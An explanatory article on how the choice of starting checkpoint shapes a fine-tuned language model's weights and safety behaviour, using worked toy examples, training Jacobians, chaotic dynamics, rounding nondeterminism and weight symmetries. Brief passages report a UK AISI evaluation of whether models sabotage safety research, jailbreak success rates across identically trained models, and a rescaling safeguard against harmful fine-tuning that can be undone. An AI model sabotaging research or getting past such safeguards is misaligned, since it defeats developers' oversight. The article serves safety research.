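# How the Starting Checkpoint Affects a Fine-Tuned Model's Weights and Safety Behaviour

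## Checkpoints, fine-tuning and the question of sensitivity

A large language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Developers who need a model for a new purpose seldom train one from scratch. Instead, they fine-tune a working model, which means training it further, usually on far fewer examples. Fine-tuning starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and the same fine-tuning from two different checkpoints produces two different models. The difference may be negligible, or one model may still refuse to help with a crime while the other no longer does. Researchers who study sensitivity to the starting checkpoint try to find out how large such differences get, whether anyone can predict them, and how much they affect safety behaviour, meaning what a model does on safety tests.

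### How training changes the weights

Language models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of connected units. A weight is the strength of one connection, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, and training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes.

A model with two weights is enough to show the procedure. It multiplies one input number by w₁ and another by w₂, then adds the results. Suppose the only training example has the input (1, 1) and the correct output 3. The loss measures how wrong the model is, and here it is half the square of the error. If the weights start at (1, 0), the output is 1, the error is −2 and the loss is 2. The gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose, which here is −2 for both. A gradient step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.25,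 both weights rise by 0.5, to (1.5, 0.5), and the loss drops to 0.5. Each further step halves the error, and the weights approach (2, 1).

Language models learn by the same kind of step, but with billions of weights. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. Pre-training is the first and largest stage. It runs for weeks or months over billions or trillions of examples and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for a particular task. Post-training then prepares the base model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as checking the answer to a mathematics problem.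 Direct preference optimization instead trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

Fine-tuning does not have to change every weight. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and learns a correction to each, formed by multiplying two thin matrices whose width is called the rank. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 25 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 adjusts 80,000. Adapters are usually chosen to save memory. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* tests 18 ranks between 2 and 512 on a model with 32 billion weights, but has no comparison with full fine-tuning because that needed too much memory. Much of the evidence about fine-tuning and safety therefore comes from low-rank updates.

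### What a checkpoint contains

Most training runs replace the plain gradient step with an optimizer such as Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and their squares, and uses them to set the size and direction of each step. These averages are the optimizer state. They aren't needed to use a model, but Inkawhich (2018), in *Saving and Loading Models*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, advises developers who plan to resume training to save them too. The resulting file is often two to three times the size of the model alone.

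The open OLMo models from the research institute AI2 allow researchers to trace training from one checkpoint to the next. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a run that loads the weights and optimizer state of OLMo 2 1B from step 1,907,359, the end of its first stage of pre-training, and continues with "mid-training" on selected data. Supervised fine-tuning starts from the mid-training endpoint, and preference optimization starts from the final supervised model. Two rounds of reinforcement learning follow, each starting from the end of the round before. The run saves a checkpoint every 200 to 1,000 updates, depending on the stage. Because each stage starts where the previous one ended, the term "starting checkpoint" is ambiguous unless the stage is named.

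The chain can also branch. *Olmo 3* (2025) released every stage and checkpoint, and *Represented but misread* (2026) follows three models post-trained from the same Olmo 3 base model: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one using reinforcement learning with no supervised stage first. Those models differ because their training differed, whereas sensitivity to the starting checkpoint is about how much the result changes when the same training is applied to a different checkpoint.

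### The training map

To isolate the effect of the start, everything else has to stand still. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write training as one update rule applied over and over. Besides the weights, the rule takes in a list of accidents: which examples land in which batch, how the software randomly alters them, and small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic. Once that list is fixed, the outcome depends on the initial weights alone. The training map F is the function that remains:

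final weights = F(starting weights)

If fine-tuning resumes with a saved optimizer state, that state is also part of the starting point, so two checkpoints with identical weights can still diverge if their optimizer states differ. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so an experimenter can fix the prompts and the random draws, but the answers will change with the weights.

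Most people care about the finished model's weights only because they affect some test score B, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses. The quantity of interest is then B(F(starting weights)), the score the model gets after training from those starting weights. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) also applies an output score to the result of a training algorithm, but its variable is the training setup, such as how much each training example counts.

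A derivative measures how much an output changes per unit of change in an input, for very small changes. It exists only where the output responds smoothly to the input, which training does not guarantee. F has many inputs and outputs, so it has one derivative for each pair of a starting weight and a final weight. The table of these derivatives is the Jacobian. In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) call the table for a whole training run the "training Jacobian".

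The two-weight model gives a simple example of such a table. Training stops when w₁ + w₂ = 3, and every step moves both weights by the same amount, so w₁ − w₂ never changes. From (1, 0), the model ends at (2, 1). If the first starting weight is 0.1 higher, the model ends at (2.05, 0.95), so the first final weight rises by half the increase and the second falls by the same amount. If the second starting weight is 0.1 higher instead, the model ends at (1.95, 1.05). The training Jacobian therefore has the rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½).

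These four numbers can be used to predict how any small change to the starting weights affects the final weights. If both starting weights go up by 0.1, the effects cancel and the model still ends at (2, 1), so training has erased the change. If one goes up by 0.1 and the other down by 0.1, the model ends at (2.1, 0.9), so training has preserved the whole change. In larger networks, the Jacobian's singular values are the factors by which training stretches or shrinks a small change along particular directions.

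The surviving change affects some test results but not others. On the training input (1, 1), the models that end at (2, 1) and (2.1, 0.9) both output 3. On the input (1, −1), which training never covered, the first outputs 1 and the second 1.2. When the fine-tuning data contain nothing about harmful requests, a safety test is more like (1, −1) than (1, 1), because the loss does not penalise differences in how the models respond to those requests.

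The size of the full table is an obstacle with real models. Belrose and Scherlis computed it for a network with 4,810 weights, where it has 23 million entries. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have 49 quintillion.

### Three questions with one name

People who ask whether fine-tuning is "sensitive to the starting checkpoint" can mean different things, and answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

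Some researchers use "sensitivity" to mean the effect of a tiny change to the starting weights. Kwok and colleagues copy a network, slightly change one copy's weights, train both copies on the same data in the same order with the same random draws, and compare the results. This is the situation the Jacobian describes. They found that networks early in training from random weights can diverge after a change to a single weight, while pre-trained networks are orders of magnitude more stable. They also argue that ordinary training, where the random draws differ too, is at least as unstable as these noise-free comparisons show.

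Others mean a different checkpoint of the same run, say one saved a few weeks later. Developers face this version of the question most often. The difference between the two checkpoints is neither tiny nor random, because training produced it. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of OLMo-1B pre-trained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). After instruction tuning, the version with more pre-training did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. These benchmarks measure capability, not safety, but the result shows that a later checkpoint is not always a better starting point. A Jacobian computed at the earlier checkpoint may not predict such a result, because it describes only the effect of small changes around that checkpoint.

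A different starting checkpoint can also mean a different model altogether. If the two models have different architectures, their weights do not correspond one to one, so the distance between the starting points is undefined. If they share an architecture, the distance can be calculated but can mislead, because two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order. Researchers can still compare the models' behaviour scores before and after the same fine-tuning. However, equal scores beforehand do not show that the models will be equally safe afterwards. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a model's answers alone can guarantee its safety after an update.

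A fourth experiment often appears beside these three but differs from them because researchers change the finished weights directly and run the safety test without any training in between. It measures B(weights + change) and does not involve F. A region in which the safety score hardly moves under such changes is called a safety basin. In the two-weight model, adding 0.1 to both weights before training has no effect, but adding 0.1 to both after training, at (2, 1), changes the answer on the training example from 3 to 3.2. A model can therefore be robust to a small change before training and sensitive to the same change afterwards, or the reverse, so a wide safety basin around a checkpoint is not by itself evidence that fine-tuning from it will be safe.

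### Who needs the answer

Developers may release a different version of a model from the one that was tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues report no confirmed cases of sabotage, but one of the four models was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. How well the result applies to the released model depends on what, if anything, changed after the snapshot.

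European rules rely on the same kind of inference. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, but signatories need not repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". It also requires lighter tests at chosen points during development. How far apart those points can safely be depends on how quickly safety behaviour can change from one checkpoint to the next. Signatories do not have to publish summaries for models that count as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

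High sensitivity can have an advantage. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 post about training in general, points out that if a model's early features persist and shape what it learns later, a mid-training test is quite informative about the final model. But two laboratories with slightly different procedures may then get different results. If late training overwrites what the model learned earlier, the laboratories' results agree more, but the mid-training test is less informative. The post leaves open whether consistency within a training run and consistency between laboratories really trade off.

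A more immediate worry for researchers is whether their own safety measurements are repeatable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines whether measured safety stays stable across random seeds and numbers of passes through the data, using 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two base models and two datasets. Some of the variation is unrelated to F, because a model that picks its words partly at random can score differently on the same test twice even if its weights are unchanged. An experiment that fine-tunes and tests each of two starting checkpoints only once cannot distinguish these sources of variation.

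Companies that let customers fine-tune their models need to predict how the training will change a model's behaviour, but so far they rely on inspecting the result. Microsoft evaluates each customer's model for harmful responses after training and before it becomes available. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes checks on the company's models, including all fine-tuned ones. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company has since closed its fine-tuning platform to new users and is winding it down, and existing fine-tuned models will work only until it retires their base models. A customer who wants the same behaviour after that must repeat the training elsewhere, from another starting model. Models whose weights anyone can download may not be inspected at all after fine-tuning, so the original developer has to take precautions before release. The *International AI Safety Report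 2026* mentions one such precaution, which is to remove examples containing dangerous knowledge from the training data. Predicting how later fine-tuning will change a model would help the developer judge whether such precautions are enough.

### The Alignment Project's questions

Funders now treat parts of this as open research problems. The Alignment Project is a global fund backed by UK AISI and a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. It began in 2025 and awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

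UK AISI's research agenda on training, *Learning Theory*, starts from the observation that runs with identical architectures can produce qualitatively different models. UK AISI asks which conditions reliably select one outcome over another, and lists the scale of the initial weights among them, along with learning-rate schedules and the order of the data. It also asks how perturbations steer a run towards or away from a given outcome, and how much a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations depends on its random initialization. These questions mostly concern training from scratch, but UK AISI also asks how rapidly models forget safety constraints during continual fine-tuning and whether anyone can derive an upper bound on that rate. It knows of no prior work on this fine-tuning problem.

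A companion agenda, UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, uses "initialization" in the other sense, to mean a trained model that is about to be trained further. One of its questions is whether consistency training, which rewards a model for answers that are consistent with each other and needs no human labels, could remove misalignment already present in the starting checkpoint. In the terms above, the hope is for low sensitivity, meaning that the training map takes good and bad starting checkpoints to equally safe models.

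## Smooth, steep and discontinuous dependence on the starting weights

"Low sensitivity" can mean several things in mathematics, and what it guarantees about a fine-tuned model ranges from a good deal to almost nothing, depending on the meaning.

### What each kind of smoothness guarantees

The weakest condition is continuity. The training map F is continuous at a starting checkpoint if, for any tolerance on the final weights, all small enough changes to the starting weights keep the final weights within that tolerance. These changes may have to be smaller than the last digit the computer stores, so continuity alone is little help to a developer swapping one checkpoint for another.

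A Lipschitz bound adds a number. F has Lipschitz constant K if, for any two starting points u and v,

distance from F(u) to F(v) ≤ K × distance from u to v

With K = 10, two checkpoints that start 0.01 apart end at most 0.1 apart. With K = 21,000, the bound allows them to end 210 apart, which is probably further than fine-tuning moves the weights, so it rules nothing out. Some continuous functions have no such constant. The square root has none because its graph becomes vertical at zero.

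Differentiability is about prediction. F is differentiable at a starting point if a single Jacobian J gives the effect of small changes,

F(start + change) ≈ F(start) + J × change

with an error that shrinks faster than the change does. The absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but no derivative at zero, where its slope switches from −1 to 1.

Differentiability doesn't tell us how small the change must be for the prediction to be accurate. That depends on how quickly the Jacobian J varies. If moving the start by a distance d changes J by at most M × d, the prediction is wrong by at most ½ × M × d². A researcher who knew M could compute J once and work out for which nearby checkpoints its predictions are accurate enough. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* uses a measure called "metasmoothness" to test by experiment whether a training setup meets a similar condition.

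### The Jacobian as a product of steps

If the loss has continuous second derivatives, each gradient step is a differentiable function of the weights. Applying finitely many differentiable functions in sequence gives another differentiable function, so the training map from starting weights to final weights is smooth, however many steps the run takes. The practical question is how steep it is.

The chain rule gives the answer. One step with step size η takes the weights w to w − η × gradient(w). Suppose a small vector d is added to w. The first term then changes by d. The gradient changes by H × d, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that records the curvature of the loss. The step therefore turns the difference d into (I − ηH)d, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The next step multiplies the result by a matrix of its own, and after T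 steps

J = (I − η_T H_T) × … × (I − η₂H₂) × (I − η₁H₁)

Each H is the Hessian for that step's batch, evaluated at the current weights. Kwok and colleagues derive the same product. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) gives a similar expression for the effect of changing a training example's importance, in which every step adds a term for that example.

In the two-weight model from the previous section, every entry of the Hessian is 1, so the curvature is 2 in the direction where both weights rise equally and 0 in the direction where one rises as much as the other falls. With a step size of 0.25, the formula gives factors of 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and 1 − 0.25 × 0 = 1. Each step therefore halved the error and left w₁ − w₂ unchanged.

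In general, each step multiplies the difference between two nearby runs along a direction with curvature h by 1 − ηh, where η is the step size. Where the curvature is positive, the loss is shaped like a bowl and the runs move towards the same minimum. Where it is negative, they sit on a ridge and move apart. With a step size of 0.01 and a curvature of −1, the difference grows by a factor of 1.01 per step, or about 21,000 over 1,000 steps. With a curvature of +1, it shrinks to about 0.00004 of its original size over the same number of steps.

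When positive curvature exceeds 2/η, the step overshoots the bottom of the bowl so far that the difference changes sign and grows instead of shrinking. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) reviews evidence that training from scratch often pushes the largest curvature up to about 2/η and keeps it there. In a small transformer (the network design behind most language models), Farid measured several curvatures 5% to 14% above the threshold, where one step multiplies differences by factors between −1.10 and −1.28. The loss still kept falling. These factors describe only one step, and the curvatures change before the next.

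Because the Hessian keeps changing, theorists often bound the worst case. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) assumes that the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance between weights. One step with step size η then multiplies the distance between two sets of weights by at most 1 + ηβ. If the loss is also convex, meaning bowl-shaped everywhere, a step size of up to 2/β never increases the distance. Hardt and colleagues used their lemma to compare training on two datasets that differ in one example, but it holds for any two sets of weights updated on the same examples with the same step size. Multiplying the bounds for all the steps therefore gives a Lipschitz constant for the training map.

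That constant depends heavily on the learning-rate schedule. With a fixed step size of 1/β, the distance doubles at every step in the worst case. If step number t has size 1/(βt), the worst-case growth factors are 2, 3/2, 4/3 and so on, which multiply to only 1,001 after 1,000 steps. *Stability of SGD* (2021) constructs non-convex losses on which training diverges in this way, so a better general bound would need further assumptions about the loss. Language models have non-convex losses, and Belrose and Scherlis attribute the directions that training stretched in their small network to non-convexity.

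Most fine-tuning uses Adam, for which the formula needs larger matrices that also track the optimizer state. Adam's updates can depend much more steeply on the starting weights than those of plain gradient descent. On its first step, Adam divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's size plus a constant, usually 10⁻⁸, so almost every weight moves up or down by about η. If an entry changes from −10⁻⁷ to +10⁻⁷, that weight's first move changes from about +0.9η to −0.9η. The rule is still smooth, but a change to the starting checkpoint that barely alters the gradient can reverse a weight's first step.

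### A double well

A loss with one weight and two minima shows how a smooth training map can still defeat prediction. Let

L = (w² − 1)² / 4

The minima are at −1 and +1, with a ridge at 0 between them. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weight changes at the rate w − w³. Time t plays the part of the step sizes added together. From a starting weight w₀, the solution is

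w(t) = w₀eᵗ / √(1 + w₀²(e²ᵗ − 1))

and its derivative with respect to w₀, the one-number version of the training Jacobian, is

eᵗ / (1 + w₀²(e²ᵗ − 1))^(3/2)

| Starting weight | Weight at t = 5 | Derivative at t = 5 | Derivative at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 26 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.0004 | 0.00000002 |

A start of 0.5 is well to one side of the ridge, and training removes the effect of small changes to it. Near the ridge, the same training amplifies small changes. Starts of +0.01 and −0.01 end near +0.83 and −0.83 at t = 5, so a gap of 0.02 grows to about 1.66.

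The derivative at 0 doesn't predict even this accurately. It gives a final gap of 148 × 0.02, or almost 3, but the two minima are only 2 apart. The derivative exists at every starting weight, but it drops from 148 to 26 within a distance of 0.01. In practice, a large M means that the Jacobian a researcher computes at one checkpoint is badly wrong at another close by.

Large steps make runs harder to predict. Farid runs ordinary gradient descent on the same loss and finds that the minima become unstable at a step size of 1, and that near 1.6 the weight jumps chaotically between the wells. Each step is still a cubic polynomial in the weight, so ten steps give a polynomial of degree 59,049, which is smooth but almost useless for predicting one run from another.

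### Growth exponents and infinite training

Comparing runs of different lengths calls for a growth rate. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent, as Farid defines it, is

exponent = (1/T) × ln(largest singular value of J)

for a run of T steps. A positive value means that some small difference has grown, and a negative value means that every small difference has shrunk. The run that multiplies a difference by 21,000 in 1,000 steps has an exponent of about 0.01 per step. At that rate, a difference of 10⁻⁷ would reach size 1 after roughly 1,600 steps.

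In the double well, with t in place of T, the run from 0.01 has an exponent of +0.65 at t = 5 and −0.62 at t = 10. The run is on the ridge, where differences grow, until about t = 4.3, when the derivative peaks near 38. It then enters the bowl, where differences shrink. As t goes to infinity, the exponent approaches −2 for every starting weight except 0, where it is always +1.

In the limit of infinite training, every positive start ends at +1 and every negative start at −1. The final weight therefore jumps at zero and is constant on either side, whereas after any finite run it varies smoothly with the start. A theorem about fully converged training would imply no sensitivity for a start of 0.01, but stopping at t = 5 would multiply small differences around that start by 26. Fine-tuning normally stops after a set number of steps, so the finite-time figure is the relevant one.

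Measured exponents vary from one starting point to another, as the double well suggests. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) trained a small network from many starting points and found that nearby runs separated exponentially for about 30 epochs (passes through the data), at rates that depended on the starting point and the learning rate. However, Kwok and colleagues saw no exponential growth in the image network they tracked, so an exponent that fits one training run may fit another badly.

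### Where training really does jump

The argument for smoothness assumed a smooth loss, exact arithmetic and fixed training data. Real training often breaks at least one of these assumptions.

Some networks contain kinks, such as the one at zero in a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Take a model with one weight w, output max(0, w) and target 1. Training from w = +0.01 pulls the weight towards 1, but at w = −0.01 the gradient is zero and the weight never moves. The final weight therefore jumps as the starting weight crosses zero, even after a single training step. The product formula does not reveal this jump, because the curvature on each side of the kink is zero or positive. *GD doesn't make the cut* (2024) raises a similar objection to the 2/η threshold, whose derivation assumes a smooth loss. Many recent language models avoid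 this particular problem by using smooth alternatives to the ReLU.

The guarantee for convex losses also fails when the loss has kinks. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, show that a gradient step can push two nearby points apart, possibly at every iteration. In their bounds, the kinks add a distance proportional to η√T, which grows much more slowly than an exponential but does not shrink to zero as the starting points get closer together.

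Developers often clip gradients, shortening any that exceed a set length to prevent very large steps. Clipping projects the gradient onto a ball, and projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart, a general fact that Bassily and colleagues rely on. Clipping therefore puts a kink in the update rule but no jump, and the worst-case factor of 1 + ηβ still applies.

Because of rounding, every computed training map is technically a step function, but its jumps are usually tiny. For a weight near 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and even a growth factor of 21,000 would only raise it to about 0.001. The 16-bit format bfloat16 is much coarser. If a training update adds 0.001 to a weight of 1 stored in bfloat16, the weight does not change, which is why training software often keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights.

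Different machines can also round differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) computes with extra digits and then rounds them off, so that training gives the same results on different types of graphics processor (GPU). This isn't enough, because two almost equal values sometimes fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. *A PDE-based Explanation of Extreme Numerical Sensitivities and Edge of Stability* (2022) isolates the effect of rounding by rescaling numbers during training with every random seed fixed. Rescaling changed the results only when it caused rounding, so rescaling by a power of two, which binary arithmetic handles exactly, left the run unchanged.

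With default software, then, F may not be a function, because the same starting weights can give different results. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with a fixed seed did not reproduce the same weights bit for bit, with either low-rank adapters or full fine-tuning. A deterministic mode made the results reproducible with no overhead at that scale, but training diverged from the default run from the first steps. A Jacobian measured in deterministic mode therefore describes a process similar, but not identical, to the training that developers usually run.

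Over a full pre-training run, such differences can affect safety. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a model with a billion weights twice, using the same seed, data order and hardware, so the runs differed only through GPU nondeterminism. They gave both models the same safety training and measured how often each jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a refusal) succeeded. The correlation between the two models' success rates was 0.851, compared with 0.985 for models that shared one pre-training run and 0.814 for models pre-trained from different seeds. Rounding-sized differences therefore lowered the correlation nearly as much as a new seed did. But pre-training starts from random weights and is very long, so the result does not show that fine-tuning amplifies rounding differences to the same degree.

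### Reinforcement learning and random draws

The answers that a model trains on in reinforcement learning can also jump, because choosing each token is a threshold operation. Suppose the model begins a refusal with probability 0.600, and the software picks the refusal whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below that probability. If the number is 0.6005, the model complies, but it would refuse with the same number if the probability were 0.601. That would change the reward and the gradient. The result of a single run with fixed random draws therefore jumps at certain starting weights.

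The average over all possible draws changes more gradually. In the example, only one draw in a thousand gives a different answer, so the average reward changes by a thousandth of the difference between the two rewards. Over a whole run, the average final score varies smoothly with the starting weights if the update rule and the score are smooth and the answers have a maximum length. This is because there are finitely many possible sequences of answers, and the probability of each varies smoothly with the starting weights.

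A smooth average can still be misleading. If half the runs end near +0.83 and half near −0.83, the average weight is close to 0, even though no run ends there. A developer who trains one model will get a weight near one of those two values, so the spread matters as much as the average.

The jumps in a single run may be small. *LODESTAR* (2026) repeated a 300-step reinforcement learning run with the same seed and training file, so only the sampled answers, the order of arithmetic and other details of execution could differ. The average score on five question-answering datasets was 0.5343 the first time and 0.5333 the second, a smaller difference than the standard deviation of 0.0054 from changing the training data seed. This was only one repetition, and question-answering scores may vary less than refusals.

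### Thresholds in safety measures

Even if F is smooth, the safety score B may not be. Suppose a model's first token can only be one that begins a refusal or one that begins a harmful answer, and let m be the refusal token's score, or logit, minus the other's. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the token with the higher logit, so if a change in the weights lowers m from +0.01 to −0.01, the model goes from always refusing to never refusing. If the model samples at temperature 1, its refusal probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the same change lowers it from 50.25% to 49.75%.

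Changes much smaller than fine-tuning can cross such thresholds. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in two 16-bit number formats and got different text for between 49% and 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. In one test on 100 mathematics problems, 59 outputs differed. At the measured step, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001 for those prompts and 5.9 for comparable prompts whose outputs agreed. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, and the answers can become very different. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found differences across hardware setups on over 90% of examples with bfloat16, but on only 2.2% with more precise 32-bit numbers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that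 other requests a server processes at the same time can also change a close choice between tokens, because they change the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

Outputs can differ in wording and still receive the same score. On a coding benchmark, Du and colleagues found that only 26% of one model's outputs were identical in the two formats, but 97.6% had the same pass-or-fail result. Refusal results could also stay the same when a model only rewords its refusal, but they could change when the first few tokens decide whether it complies.

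Testing many prompts makes each jump in the refusal rate smaller. With 1,000 prompts, each flip moves the rate by 0.1 percentage points, and the rate looks smooth if the prompts reach their thresholds at different points. But if hundreds of them have almost the same margin, a small change in the weights can flip them together. A researcher who records only refusals would then see a sudden collapse in safety, even though m had declined steadily through zero.

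Repeated sampling avoids the threshold but adds noise. Chang and colleagues took 20 responses to each prompt and recorded the share that were not refusals. The probability of a non-refusal varies smoothly with the weights, but an estimate from 20 responses moves in steps of 5 percentage points and has a standard error of about 11 points when the probability is near 50%.

The choice of measure also determines which mathematical tools apply. *GradShield* (2026), a method for filtering harmful examples out of fine-tuning data, estimates each example's effect from the gradient of a safety score, and its theorem requires the score to be differentiable in the weights. The probability of refusal can meet this requirement, but a yes-or-no measure of refusal under greedy decoding cannot, because it jumps when the model stops refusing. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the gradient gives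 no sign of the change even just before it happens.

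## Models that behave alike but respond differently to training

Two developers who say they are fine-tuning "the same model" may mean that they loaded the same weights, or only that their models give the same answer to every input. If the weights and optimizer state match, the training map F produces the same result for both models. Models that match only in their answers may still differ after the same training, because many sets of weights can compute the same function and training acts on the weights.

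### One function, two starting points

The model f(x) = abx multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. Any pair with ab = 1 returns the input unchanged, so (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) give identical outputs. Both models are then fine-tuned on a single example with input 1 and target 0.5, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.0001. Both start with an error of 0.5. The gradient for a is the error times b, and the gradient for b is the error times a.

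| Start (a, b) | Gradient | Weights after one step | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.99995, 0.99995) | 0.9999 |
| (100, 0.01) | (0.005, 50) | (99.9999995, 0.005) | about 0.5 |

The first model has barely moved, while the second has finished training. For small steps, the output changes by roughly the step size times the error times (a² + b²). The value of a² + b² is 2 at the first start and about 10,000 at the second. A step size of 0.001 would be harmless from (1, 1), but from (100, 0.01) it would send the output past the target to −4, because the curvature there is about 10,000, well above the stability threshold of 2/0.001 = 2,000.

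Adam reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it. On its first step, Adam moves each weight by about the same amount, however large its gradient is. If that amount is 0.0001, the output falls from 1 to 0.9998 when the weights start at (1, 1), and from 1 to 0.99 when they start at (100, 0.01). The second drop is still about fifty times the first, because the model multiplies any change in b by 100.

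With enough steps, both models learn to output 0.5x and behave alike again. In a model with a second input, the difference can be permanent. Let f = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, with both products starting at 1, and train on the input (1, 1) with target 1. If all four weights start at 1, both products fall to 0.5. If a₁ instead starts at 100 and b₁ at 0.01, the first product falls almost to 0 before the second has moved much, and training ends with the second near 1. Both trained models fit the example. The input (1, −1) again stands for a safety test that the fine-tuning data do not cover. Both models gave 0 on it before training. Afterwards, the model whose weights all started at 1 still gives 0, while the other gives about −1.

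### Where real networks have this freedom

A ReLU unit's output doubles when its input doubles. So if we multiply the weights leading into the unit by any positive number and divide the weights leading out of it by the same number, the network's function does not change. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, call the original and rescaled weights "observationally equivalent" and show how the rescaling changes the gradient and the Hessian.

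A language model's weights can also change in other ways that leave its output the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys several of them. In attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much each token draws on the others, the scores depend on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two leaves the scores unchanged. Where a normalization layer directly follows a weight matrix, the matrix's overall size may not affect the output, but it does affect training. Doubling the matrix halves its gradient, so a plain gradient step changes the matrix only a quarter as much relative to its size.

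Some weight changes that preserve a model's function don't affect how it responds to training. If a developer swaps two hidden units along with all their connections, training produces the same network with those two units swapped. Zhao and colleagues report that for certain networks with tanh units, the function determines the weights up to such swaps and changes of sign. Sign changes don't affect the response to training either, so two of these networks that agree on every possible input would also respond alike to training. ReLU networks can allow further, less obvious weight changes that preserve the function, and attention allows changes by invertible matrices.

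Rescaling may make up only a small share of the weight changes that leave a network's outputs the same. *Flat oceans* (2026) finds 3,221 independent directions in which the weights of a small trained ReLU network can move without changing its outputs on 10,000 images, at least to first order. Rescaling accounts for 192 of them.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that the effect also occurs beyond toy models. As a safeguard against harmful fine-tuning, they rescaled parts of a language model, which barely changed its benchmark scores. Fine-tuning that worked on the original model failed on the rescaled one, including with AdamW (a common version of Adam) and Muon, a newer optimizer. They also prove that someone who knows enough about the safeguard can undo it, though this makes the model larger.

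### Distances, basin widths and Jacobian norms

Rescaling complicates most of the measures researchers use for sensitivity. The starts (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) are about 99 apart but compute the same function, while (1, 1) and (1.5, 1) are only 0.5 apart but give outputs that differ by 50% on every non-zero input. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) points out that rescaling one of two ReLU networks can make the distance between them arbitrarily large. A small distance between checkpoints is more informative if one came from the other through a little extra training than if someone rescaled one of them in between.

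Basin widths have the same problem. Suppose a model counts as unchanged while its output stays within 10% of the original. At (1, 1), either weight can move by 0.1. At (100, 0.01), b can move by only 0.001, while a can move by 10. Dinh and colleagues prove that almost any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has an equivalent whose largest curvature exceeds any chosen number. Measuring volume instead of width doesn't help, because the region of nearly constant loss extends infinitely along the curve of equivalent weights. Every minimum they consider has a basin of infinite volume, so volume cannot rank the basins. Their results concern the loss, but the same argument applies to a safety score that depends only on a model's outputs, since equivalent models share that score.

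A Jacobian's singular values depend even on the units of the weights. The first two-weight model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, had a training Jacobian with rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½), whose largest singular value is 1. Suppose a researcher records w₁ in units a hundred times smaller, so that every value of w₁ becomes a hundred times larger, without changing the training. The rows become (½, −50) and (−0.005, ½), and the largest singular value rises to about 50. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) traces such inconsistencies to a measure of distance that researchers leave implicit when they compute gradients, Hessians and volumes.

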